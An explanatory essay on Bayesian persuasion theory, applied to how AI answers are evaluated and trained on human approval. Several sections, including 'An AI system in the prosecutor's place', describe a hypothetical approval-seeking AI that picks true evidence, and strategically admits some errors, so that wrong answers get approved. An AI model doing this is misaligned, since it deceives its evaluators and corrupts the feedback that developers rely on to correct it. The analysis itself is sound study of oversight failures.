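# Bayesian persuasion: how a sender who selects the evidence can exploit a rational evaluator

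## When an argument counts as evidence

Bayesian persuasion, a topic in information economics, concerns a sender who chooses what evidence to show and a receiver who sees that evidence and then acts. In the standard model, the receiver revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows what the sender wants, and the sender never falsifies anything. The central result is that in many cases he can still get her to act in his favour more often than she would have without him, just by choosing what she sees. The textbook case is a prosecutor before a judge. In a newer case, a person judges the output of an AI system, and her verdicts can feed back into that system.

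Suppose that an evaluator must approve or reject an AI system's answer to the question of why a company's program keeps crashing. According to the answer, the caching code is at fault. To check this properly, she would have to reproduce the crash, which would take most of a day, and she has forty more answers to review. The AI system justifies its answer by pointing out that the crashes began in the week when the caching code changed. She can confirm in a minute that this is true, but she must still decide how much it should change her confidence in the answer.

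Her verdict matters beyond this one answer if the developer trains on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs or mark which of two they prefer. The developer usually fits a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. Training therefore increases approval, which goes together with correctness as long as evaluators approve right answers and reject wrong ones. But when an evaluator approves a wrong answer because its justification convinced her, training makes similar justifications more likely, whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

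### The arithmetic of being convinced

Before she reads the justification, the evaluator gives some probability to the answer's being right. This is her prior. The probability she gives it afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule fixes how she should get from one to the other, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5:

$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\neg h\mid e)} \;=\; \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}$$

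Here $h$ is the claim that the answer is right and $e$ is the evidence, which is the justification. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. She should raise her belief in the claim if the ratio is above one, lower it if the ratio is below one, and leave it unchanged if the ratio is exactly one, however impressive the evidence sounds.

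Suppose her prior that the answer is right is 0.6, because about six in ten of the system's answers to such questions have turned out right. From experience, she estimates that a justification this good accompanies 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, and her posterior is 6/7, about 0.86.

Whether 0.86 is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If approving a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, she should approve only at odds of 4 to 1 or better, so her approval threshold is a posterior of 0.8. The justification moved her past that threshold, as any justification with a likelihood ratio above about 2.7 would have. Anyone who wants her approval can get it by moving her from 0.79 to 0.81, but gains nothing more by moving her from 0.86 to 0.99.

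### Why some fallacies are reasonable

All of this assumes that an argument can have a likelihood ratio. Logic textbooks have mostly treated arguments differently, listing some as informal fallacies, which are arguments that seem good but supposedly are not. One is the appeal to authority (an expert said so, therefore it is true). Another is the argument from ignorance, which rests on missing evidence. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't.

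Arguments on the list of fallacies can have the same structure as arguments most people accept. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" argues from missing evidence, but most people would accept it after fifty good trials. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, matched three classic fallacies with widely accepted arguments of the same structure and concluded that the fault in the bad examples must lie in their content. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already taken the view that textbook arguments from ignorance are weak rather than unsound.

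The likelihood ratio explains why the lack of a disproof is weak evidence for ghosts. If a drug were toxic, fifty competent trials would very probably have turned up a side effect, so finding none is much more likely if the drug is safe. By contrast, nobody has a test that would reliably establish the absence of ghosts, so the lack of a disproof is about as likely whether or not ghosts exist. Most people's prior for ghosts is also very low.

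Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give an everyday example. Someone asks the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This answer is worthless if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, and conclusive if everybody has. The odds form handles the cases in between. Assume that Smith is about as likely as his colleagues to have replied, and that any reply he sends is honest. If he is coming, he will certainly not have said that he isn't. If he isn't coming, he will have kept quiet only if he is one of the people who haven't replied. The same answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, when half the replies are in, and 10 when nine in ten are in.

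Appeals to authority work similarly, since an expert's word is evidence to the extent that she would have said something else if the claim were false. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) credits Kevin Korb with a Bayesian treatment of this fallacy. It also distinguishes two senses in which an argument can be strong. The first is how strongly the audience believes the conclusion after hearing the argument, which is the posterior. The second is how much the argument changed that belief, and the likelihood ratio is one way to measure it. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid but changes nobody's belief. The second sense is more useful for judging a justification, because a system with a good enough record would meet the threshold for approval without any justification. It also lets two evaluators with different priors agree on how good a justification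 is, even if only one of them approves the answer.

People's ratings follow this account, at least in direction. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues, one of them about privatising public transport, and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should now be. Ratings averaged 5.58 for arguments from a reliable source and 3.21 for those from an unreliable one. They averaged 4.53 for positive evidence and 4.27 for negative evidence, and 4.47 for characters who already leaned towards the claim and 4.32 for those who leaned less. All three differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but the source made far more difference than the other two factors.

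The gap between positive and negative evidence can be reasonable rather than a prejudice against missing evidence. If a test catches 70% of toxic drugs and clears 90% of safe ones, and a drug is as likely to be toxic as safe, a positive result makes the drug 87.5% likely to be toxic, while a negative result makes it only 75% likely to be safe. Many real tests also produce few false alarms and more misses, and for them a reasonable person should find the positive argument somewhat stronger.

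Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the experiments to circular and slippery-slope arguments. Later work tried to predict the exact ratings people would give an argument. The review *Rational argument, rational inference* describes an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen on arguments of the form "this policy is bad, because Hitler had the same policy". Participants rated how convinced the listener should be, then estimated what share of bad policies, and what share of good ones, Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions from those estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in ratings across topics, with no parameters adjusted to improve the fit. However, this figure describes group averages over five topics, and the predictions could fit individuals much less well. For appeals to authority, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal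 to Expert Opinion*, found ratings "broadly consistent" with a Bayesian model.

There is fairly good evidence that people evaluate ordinary arguments sensibly. But in these studies the experimenters wrote the arguments and assigned them to participants according to the study design, so nobody had picked an argument because it would persuade the person reading it.

### The same sentence from two speakers

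The likelihood ratio of a sentence depends on the whole process that put it in front of the reader, including the speaker, not just on its wording. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) formalize this in *Argument Content and Argument Source* with a small model in which a source's report depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. Averaging over the reader's uncertainty about reliability gives one ordinary likelihood ratio that accounts for both source and message.

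Such a model can produce the evaluator's own numbers. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that her source is reliable, meaning that it gives a favourable report exactly when the answer is right. If the source is unreliable, it gives a favourable report half the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. A favourable report then has probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the answer is right, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is wrong, which gives the ratio of 4 from before. A single report from this source cannot multiply her odds by more than 4, however conclusive it sounds, whereas a report from a source she trusted completely would settle the question.

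If the unreliable source always reports something favourable instead of tossing a coin, and nothing else changes, the two probabilities become 1 and 0.4, the ratio drops to 2.5, and the posterior is 0.79, just under her threshold. She should now reject the answer, even though she trusts the source as much as before and the report has the same words.

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people combine source and message in roughly this way. In the first, 97 sixth-form students judged claims, such as that a drug was safe, based on either one study or fifty. The person making the claim had read about the studies either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". Good evidence and a good source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the model predicts.

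The second experiment measured 120 undergraduates' beliefs about an energy drink before and after they read a message from either a consumer watchdog or the same sort of circular email. When the message gave athletes' endorsements, the watchdog changed beliefs significantly more than the email did. When it gave percentages and laboratory tests, the two sources did not differ significantly in their effect. Hahn and colleagues consider the overall pattern compatible with the Bayesian account, and with 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The result is still slightly worrying, because anyone who can send a circular email can write "independent scientific tests" in it. Ideally, the technical message would have been less persuasive when it came from the email.

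An unreliable source in these studies is one that knows little or gets things wrong. But an accurate, well-informed speaker can also give the evaluator almost no information. For example, two colleagues might each tell her, in identical words, that the crashes began the week the caching code changed. The first opened the records and passed on the first relevant fact she found. The second, who had already decided to blame the caching code, read the error logs, the change history and two years of customer complaints, then passed on the fact that looked worst for it.

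Both colleagues are telling the truth. The coincidence of dates is real evidence when it comes from the first colleague, because if the caching code were not causing the crashes, the first fact that colleague came across would probably have pointed somewhere else. It may be almost no evidence when it comes from the second, because a big enough pile of records will contain something that looks bad for the caching code whether or not it causes the crashes. If the evaluator learned her ratio of 4 from people like the first colleague and applies it to the second, she arrives at 0.86 and approves. If the correct ratio is close to 1, she should have stayed near 0.6 and rejected. Checking the fact does not help her, because it is true. Asking whether the speaker knows the subject does not help either, because the second colleague has read far more than the first.

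People sometimes account for the way evidence has been selected. Hahn and colleagues discuss a reference letter whose only praise for a student, James, is that he is punctual and polite. Although these are good qualities, readers may think less of him because they expect a referee to mention the best things she knows, and infer that she had nothing better to say. How far their opinion falls depends on who wrote the letter. This is the right sort of inference, and people make it without training in probability. But readers of a reference know what referees are trying to do and roughly how much they know about their students. An evaluator of an AI system's justification may not know how many other justifications were possible, or how strongly earlier rounds of approval have shaped the one she sees.

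Training on approval favours whatever gets an answer over the threshold, and in that respect its product is closer to the second colleague than to the first. People who judge ordinary arguments well rely on a sense of how often similar arguments accompany true claims, which they have built up over years of talking to other people. Does that sense still protect them when the arguments they see have been selected for persuasiveness?

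## How a sender can persuade a fully rational receiver

A sender can exploit an evaluator even if she avoids the mistake of treating a hand-picked fact as if she had come across it by chance. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. The receiver in their model knows exactly how the sender selects what she sees and draws the correct conclusion from every message. Even so, the sender can often do better for himself than by showing her everything or nothing.

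### The model

The receiver is uncertain about some fact, which economists call the state of the world. It might be whether a defendant is guilty, or whether an answer is right. She and the sender have the same prior for it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, divides the game into six steps:

1. The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule that fixes how probable each message is in each state.
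2. The receiver observes which signal he chose.
3. Chance determines the state, according to the prior.
4. Chance determines the message, according to the signal and the state.
5. The receiver sees the message.
6. She updates her prior by Bayes' rule and takes whatever action is best for her given her posterior.

The sender influences the receiver only through the first step. He chooses before he knows how the evidence will turn out, and he can't hide or alter the result afterwards. This is a strong assumption, and whether anything binds an AI system in this way is a separate question.

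Two other assumptions are less restrictive than they look. The model lets the sender choose any signal, including one that reveals the state completely. No real investigator can always discover the truth, but the state can stand for the result of the most thorough investigation he could carry out, and he then chooses how much of that result to make available. The model also doesn't prevent him from ordering a second test when the first one disappoints him, because a plan such as "if the first test is negative, run another" is itself a signal and was already among his options in step 1.

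### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is more likely than innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge also convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. Without that assumption, the prosecutor would have to raise her probability of guilt slightly above one half, which would barely lower his chance of a conviction.

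The prosecutor's signal is his investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everybody, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If he runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

His best investigation has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", and so do 3/7 of the innocent ones. The other 4/7 get "innocent".

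The prosecutor can do this without lying. Suppose the culprit left a footprint, and the shoe size matches every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The prosecutor orders a shoe-size comparison and truthfully reports the result, but doesn't order the DNA test that would have told the guilty from the innocent. The judge knows how common the shoe size is and that the prosecutor could have ordered the DNA test.

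Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The shoe size matches all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge learns of a match, she therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly one half and convicts. When there is no match, she is certain that the defendant is innocent and acquits. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, half of whom are innocent, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

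The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and she has already taken this into account. Given a match, guilt is as likely as innocence, so acquitting everyone with a match would produce just as many unjust verdicts as convicting them.

The judge's knowledge limits what the prosecutor can do. If he chose a trait that matched 40 of the 70 innocent defendants, only 30 of the 70 matching defendants, or about 43%, would be guilty. The judge would know this and acquit everybody. A naive judge who overestimated the strength of the evidence would keep convicting.

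### An AI system in the prosecutor's place

Now suppose an AI system gives answers that are right 30% of the time, and an evaluator approves an answer if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be right. The system, or whatever process shaped it, decides what evidence accompanies each answer. If the answer is a fix for a crashing program, the evidence might be whether the fix passes a certain set of tests. Suppose every right fix passes, along with 3/7 of the wrong ones, and the evaluator knows both pass rates.

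She approves 60 answers out of 100, and 30 of those are wrong. With no evidence, she would have approved none, and with conclusive evidence, she would have approved only the 30 correct ones. A developer who measured accuracy by her approvals would think the system was twice as accurate as it is.

She approves 30 of the 70 wrong answers, so her false-approval rate is 3/7. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of her approvals that are wrong, which is 30 out of 60, or one half.

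### The formulas for any prior and threshold

The same reasoning gives a solution for any prior $p$ and approval threshold $t$, as long as $p$ is below $t$. The sender wants approval whether the answer is right or wrong. He should certainly attach the favourable message to every right answer, since this makes the message more credible and also earns approvals. The remaining choice is the share $q$ of wrong answers that get the favourable message too. After seeing that message, the evaluator's posterior is

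$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

She approves if this is at least $t$. The sender raises $q$ until the posterior falls to exactly $t$, which happens at

$$q \;=\; \frac{p\,(1-t)}{(1-p)\,t}.$$

This is the false-approval rate. The probability that she approves an answer is then

$$p+(1-p)\,q \;=\; p+\frac{p\,(1-t)}{t} \;=\; \frac{p}{t}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $t = 0.5$, the false-approval rate is 0.15/0.35, or 3/7, and the approval probability is 0.6, as in the courtroom. If the evaluator requires a posterior of 0.9, the false-approval rate falls to 0.03/0.63, or 1/21, and the approval probability to 1/3. She still approves all the right answers, but only about 3 of every 70 wrong ones. A stricter threshold therefore helps her a great deal against this sender, though it can have drawbacks that the example leaves out.

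The false-approval rate $q$ is the prior odds divided by the threshold odds. For a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.9, this is 3/7 divided by 9, or 1/21. The favourable message has a likelihood ratio of $1/q$, here 21, which is exactly enough to raise the receiver's belief from the prior to the threshold.

The evaluator with forty more answers to review had a prior of 0.6 that an answer was right, and she needed a probability of at least 0.8 to approve it. With the justifications she was used to, she would approve 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That is 56 approvals out of 100 answers, of which 8 would be wrong. A sender who designed the signal around her prior and threshold would get 75 approvals, of which 15 would be wrong, even if she knew exactly what he was doing. His favourable message would have a likelihood ratio of 8/3, compared with the 4 she was used to, because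 8/3 is just enough to raise her probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

### What Bayes' rule rules out

A single message can move a rational receiver's posterior almost anywhere, but the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes-plausible. The judge's posterior is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior.

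A rational person can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If the judge thought that the evidence would on average make her more confident of guilt, she would have a reason to be more confident already. So the sender can't raise her belief on average. He can only choose how her possible beliefs are spread around that average, and he benefits because her action doesn't change in proportion to her belief. Raising her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 gets him a conviction, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0 leaves him no worse off, because she was going to acquit anyway.

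Bayes-plausibility also implies that $p/t$ is the largest share of answers the sender can get approved. Suppose the evaluator approves a share $A$ of all answers. Her posterior is at least $t$ each time she approves and at least 0 each time she rejects, so her average posterior is at least $tA$. Since that average must equal $p$, $A$ can't exceed $p/t$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver gives the sender a larger gain. A sender who can't commit to a signal may gain less than these formulas give, but he can't gain more unless the receiver makes mistakes.

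There is no further restriction. For any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it, and there is a recipe for finding the signal. Let $\mu_0(\omega)$ be the prior probability of state $\omega$. Let $\mu_s(\omega)$ be the probability that the receiver should give that state after message $s$, and let $\tau_s$ be how often she should end up with that posterior. The sender then sends message $s$ in state $\omega$ with probability

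$$\pi(s\mid\omega) \;=\; \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule solved for the probability of each message in each state. The message that gives the judge a posterior of 0.5 should occur 60% of the time, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones. These are the probabilities in the investigation described above. The method works because, in each state, the probabilities of all the messages add up to one exactly when the posteriors average to the prior.

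The prosecutor could instead have given the judge posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9. These must average to the prior of 0.3, so the judge would reach 0.9 only a quarter of the time and convict 25 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor has no reason to choose this option, even though it would give the judge a much better idea of who is guilty.

Kamenica points out that beliefs formed by Bayes' rule are well calibrated, meaning that when the receiver gives a state a certain probability, the state holds in that proportion of cases. The judge, for example, expects half of her convictions to be correct, and half of them are. Checking whether an evaluator's confidence matches her accuracy would therefore not reveal this kind of persuasion, because an informed evaluator would pass the check while approving 3/7 of the wrong answers.

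Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender never needs messages more elaborate than a recommended action. If two different justifications would each bring the evaluator's posterior to at least 0.8, he can replace both with the word "approve". Her posterior after that word is a weighted average of the two original posteriors, so it is also at least 0.8. For a rational evaluator who knows the signal, a long and well-written justification therefore gets no more approvals than a bare recommendation issued under the same rule. If better prose wins more approvals in practice, either it carries information that the recommendation lacked, or the evaluator doesn't understand how the sender selected it.

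### Finding the best signal on a graph

Since any Bayes-plausible spread of posteriors is available, the sender can look for the best one directly, without comparing investigations or tests. When there are only two states, he can do this by graphing his payoff against the receiver's posterior. If the receiver is an evaluator who approves or rejects, the graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for posteriors below $t$ and 1 for posteriors of $t$ or higher.

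Any signal with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph. The sender's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. With posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the line rises from 0 to 1, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.25, which matches the 25 convictions.

The sender wants the highest such line. If the prior is below the threshold, this line runs from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top edge of the step. Its slope is $1/t$, so its height at the prior $p$ is $p/t$. The sender's best payoff therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to $t$, and stays at 1 for higher priors. In the courtroom example, it is twice the prior up to 0.5 and 1 after that.

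This upper outline is the concave closure of the payoff. A function is concave if a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The concave closure is the lowest concave function that is never below the payoff. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when, at the prior, the concave closure is higher than his payoff.

The graph also shows what he should do if he doesn't know the threshold. Suppose that half of all evaluators approve at 0.5 and half at 0.9, and he can't tell which is which. His payoff now rises to one half at 0.5 and to 1 at 0.9. The line from the corner to the second step is steeper than the line to the first, so he aims for 0.9. With a prior of 0.3, both kinds of evaluator then approve a third of the answers. If he had aimed for 0.5, only the lenient ones would have approved, 60% of the time, for an average of 30%. The lenient evaluators approve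 fewer bad answers here because the strict ones lead him to aim higher.

Nobody can draw the graph when there are many possible states. Kamenica cites a proof by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is extremely hard in general. This difficulty does little to protect an evaluator who approves or rejects answers that are either right or wrong, because her sender only has to calculate one number, the share of wrong answers that receive the favourable message.

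The concave closure construction is much older than the Bayesian persuasion model. From 1966 to 1968, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of game theorists that included Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One concern was that the Russians might learn something about the American arsenal from American conduct in a series of arms control conferences. Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeat the same game indefinitely, where only one of them knows which of two possible games they are playing. They worked out how much that player should reveal through his moves by finding the concave closure, which they called the concavification.

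Two other papers came closer to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo (2007) studied a sender who controls the flow of public information but can choose only how many times to run one fixed test with two possible results. Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal, working at the same time as Kamenica and Gentzkow, solved a case in which the receiver has private information about her own preferences. Kamenica and Gentzkow's contribution was to let the sender choose any signal and to solve the problem for general preferences.

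### When the sender gains, and how much he reveals

Kamenica and Gentzkow give two conditions that together guarantee that the sender gains. First, there must be some information that he would want to share if he had it, because it would lead the receiver to do something he prefers to her default action. Second, a small change in her belief must leave her action unchanged. Evidence that sometimes moves her belief in the sender's favor must at other times move it the other way, and the second condition lets him keep that opposite move too small to change what she does. If she has a finite number of actions to choose from, the second condition holds unless she is exactly undecided between two of them.

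How much the sender reveals depends on how his payoff curves as the receiver's belief changes. If it is strictly convex (curving upwards), he does best by spreading her beliefs as far apart as possible, which means full disclosure. If it is strictly concave, any spread hurts him, so he reveals nothing. In an earlier working paper, *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) apply this to two extremes. A sender with the same preferences as the receiver has a convex payoff and gains from informing her. A sender with exactly opposite preferences has a concave payoff and can never gain from persuasion.

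A payoff that is linear in the evaluator's posterior is the borderline case. Suppose the evaluator scores each answer with her posterior instead of approving or rejecting it, and the sender wants the highest average score. Her average posterior equals her prior whatever he does, so he gains nothing by selecting evidence. The prosecutor gains because the judge has to turn a probability into a yes or a no. If a developer collects scores but keeps only the answers above some cutoff, the sender's payoff again jumps at the cutoff.

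With the step payoff, the prosecutor's best strategy is partial disclosure that leaves the judge certain when she acquits and exactly undecided when she convicts. If some of the defendants she acquitted were guilty, he could move them to the "guilty" result, which would get him more convictions and make that result more credible. If she were more confident than she needed to be when she convicted, he could add a few more innocent defendants to that result without changing her verdict. More generally, when the receiver takes the action that is worst for the sender, she is certain that it is right for her, and when she takes the one he favours, she is undecided between it and another action (apart from some special cases). A sender who doesn't know exactly what the receiver knows or wants has to leave a margin, so she needn't be exactly undecided.

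Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who honestly tells some customers that a car is not right for them. Customers who don't hear this from him become more confident that the car suits them. Ideally for the salesman, they become just confident enough to buy.

An AI system that followed the optimal signal would do something similar. It would openly mark 40 of its 70 wrong answers as wrong. An evaluator who spot-checked these admissions would find them all correct, but she would be mistaken to conclude that the system labeled the other 60 answers just as reliably. The admissions make her willing to approve those 60, half of which are wrong.

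### When the system is usually right

So far the prior has been below the threshold, so the sender has needed evidence to get approval. If the prior is at or above the threshold, the evaluator approves without any evidence. Revealing evidence can't get the sender more approvals, and it could lose him some by taking her belief below the threshold. If he reveals nothing, she approves every answer, including the wrong ones.

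This matters for capable systems because a better record means a higher prior. The following figures are for an evaluator who has a threshold of 0.8 and knows how accurate the system is. The sender chooses the signal most likely to get approval. When the prior is above the threshold, he is assumed to reveal nothing.

| Right answers out of 100 | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved | False-approval rate |
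|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 60 | 75 | 15 | 38% |
| 72 | 90 | 18 | 64% |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 100% |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 100% |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 100% |

As the system improves from 40 to 80 right answers, its wrong answers fall from 60 to 20, but the number of wrong answers she approves doubles from 10 to 20. A better record makes a favourable message easier to believe, so the sender can attach one to a larger share of the wrong answers. Once the system passes 80, she approves fewer wrong answers only because the system makes fewer, since her review no longer catches any.

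In the last three rows, she acts reasonably on what she knows, but the sender may still have harmed her. The system may have been able to identify the 5 wrong answers in the last row for her, but a system rewarded only for approval has no incentive to do so. If the developer then trains on her verdicts, all 5 count as successes.

The relevant prior is the one for the particular kind of answer. If an evaluator knows that a system is right 95% of the time on routine questions and 40% of the time on difficult ones, she should expect an approval-seeking sender to tell her nothing of value about the routine ones. On the difficult ones, she should expect some real information, including frank admissions of error, because he couldn't get her approval otherwise.

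### Closer preferences can mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender may reveal either more or less information as his interests come closer to the receiver's. Closer preferences make it more worthwhile to inform the receiver, because she is more likely to use the information as the sender would like. But they can also make her easier to persuade, so the sender needs to reveal less to persuade her.

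The second effect appears when the evaluator's threshold changes. The sender always wants approval, so a lower threshold brings her preferences closer to his, but it also leaves her with less information. With a prior of 0.3, he lets through 1/21 of the wrong answers when her threshold is 0.9 and 3/7 of them when it is 0.5. If her threshold drops to 0.3, he tells her nothing and all of the wrong answers pass.

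The kind of disagreement between sender and receiver can matter more than its size. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician, who wants to choose the best policy for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed one that his industry favours. He commissions a study that reveals everything if the weight on the best policy for society is more than one half, and no study if it is less. His choice doesn't depend on how extreme the industry's favoured policy is. He can't shift the politician's policy on average, because he can't shift her average belief, so he can affect only how closely her policy follows the facts.

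The outcome can be very different when the sender can say anything he likes after learning the facts. The 2009 working paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow compares the two cases for a sender who agrees with the receiver about how her action should respond to the facts but always wants it to be higher by a fixed amount. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of such talk, no communication is possible once that amount exceeds a quarter of the range of possible states. A sender who commits to a signal beforehand discloses everything, however large the amount.

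Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, looked for conditions under which bringing the sender's payoff closer to the receiver's leads the sender to reveal more information. In their setting, the sender's payoff depends only on the mean of the receiver's posterior. Adding a fixed multiple of the receiver's payoff to the sender's never makes it optimal for the sender to reveal strictly less information, and under a condition on the shape of the sender's payoff, it makes revealing more information optimal. This condition is demanding, but it holds in some common cases, such as when a seller tries to persuade someone to buy a product without knowing exactly how keen she is.

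In Curello and Sinander's model, a sender who is averse to inequality, meaning that he minds the receiver's bad prospects more than he values her good ones, may reveal strictly less than one who doesn't care about her at all. Informative evidence leaves her with good prospects after some messages and poor ones after others, so a sender who dislikes that contrast enough will prefer to show her less. Curello and Sinander also find that no change in the prior leads the sender to reveal more in every case, even if his payoffs are limited to those with a simple S shape. The pattern in the table above, where a better record leads to less disclosure, therefore depends on the yes-or-no decision and doesn't hold in general.

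Suppose the evaluator can only approve or reject, and the sender has some concern for correctness. Let approval of a right answer be worth 1 to the sender, approval of a wrong one $w$, and any rejection 0. The original prosecutor has $w = 1$. If $w$ is 0.5, or even 0.01, the sender's best signal is exactly the same, because he still gains whenever a wrong answer is approved. If $w$ is negative, he wants wrong answers rejected and reveals everything, whatever the prior. A developer who penalises a system for wrong approvals would therefore see no improvement from this sender until the penalty outweighed the reward for approval, and the developer can penalise only errors that somebody eventually notices.

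## What a rational evaluator can and cannot lose

In the example with 30 right answers out of 100 and an approval threshold of 0.5, the prosecutor's signal gets 60 approvals from an evaluator who would otherwise have given none, and half of them go to wrong answers. "Exploiting" her could mean shifting her actions towards what he wants, giving her false beliefs, or making her decide worse than she would have without him. Whether he has exploited her in this example depends on which meaning is used.

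| Evidence she sees | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The sender's best signal | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The signal clearly changes her actions, but its effect on her beliefs is harder to judge. It raises her probability for 30 of the wrong answers from 0.3 to 0.5, which is further from the truth. But it lowers her probability for the other 40 to zero, so her average for all 70 wrong answers falls from 0.3 to about 0.21. For the right answers, her probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5. On average, the signal brings her beliefs closer to the truth. She also isn't deceived about the 60 answers she approves, since she knows that half of them are wrong.

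The signal doesn't make the evaluator's decisions worse. If she rejects everything, she is correct about the 70 wrong answers. With the signal, she is correct about the 30 right answers she approves and the 40 wrong ones she rejects, which is also 70. She now approves 30 wrong answers instead of rejecting 30 right ones, and she considers these mistakes equally bad.

Full disclosure would have given the evaluator 30 more correct verdicts, and she gets none of them. Similarly, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when a firm designs a product trial, the best design for the firm leaves the consumer no better off than if she had never tried the product.

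### Why evidence she understands cannot hurt her

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule does at least as well with a signal as with the same signal after noise is added to its messages, whatever her prior and whatever decision she faces. Enough noise removes all the information from any signal, so free evidence is never worse than none.

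This last case has a short proof. Let $u(a,\omega)$ be the evaluator's payoff from action $a$ in state $\omega$, and let $a_0$ be the action she would take without evidence. As before, $\mu_s$ is her posterior after message $s$, and $\tau_s$ is how often she receives that message. After any message she can still choose $a_0$, so her best action must be at least as good:

$$\sum_s \tau_s \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\mu_s}[u(a,\omega)] \;\ge\; \sum_s \tau_s\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_s}[u(a_0,\omega)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[u(a_0,\omega)].$$

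The equality holds because her posteriors average to her prior $\mu_0$, and the expected payoff of a fixed action is linear in her beliefs.

The evaluator gains only if some message makes her strictly prefer an action other than $a_0$. The prosecutor's signal never does, because even the favourable message leaves her indifferent between the two verdicts.

Doing no worse than without evidence is a low standard, because the evaluator can still do worse than she did with ordinary justifications. Suppose the evaluator with a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8 loses 1 point for rejecting a right answer and 4 for approving a wrong one. If she rejects all of 100 answers, she loses 60 points. With the justifications she was used to, she rejects 12 right answers and approves 8 wrong ones, so she loses 44 points. With the signal designed around her threshold, she rejects no right answers but approves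 15 wrong ones, and loses 60 again. She therefore loses 16 more points when optimised justifications replace ordinary ones. She also spends time reading them, which Blackwell's result does not account for.

The evaluator could recover something by checking answers herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who has just seen the "guilty" result would benefit from even a little more information. Suppose the evaluator in the table has a quick test that every right answer passes and a tenth of wrong answers fail. If she runs it on the 60 answers with the favourable message, she catches 3 more wrong ones and gets 73 verdicts correct.

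But a sender who knows about the test can let through about 33 wrong answers instead of 30. About 30 of them pass the test, so she is back at 70. The same adjustment works for any test that catches up to 4/7 of wrong answers, provided that his selection doesn't affect how likely they are to fail it. If the test catches exactly 4/7, he can stop selecting altogether, because it removes as many wrong answers as his selection did. A test that he anticipates benefits her only if it catches more than 4/7 of wrong answers.

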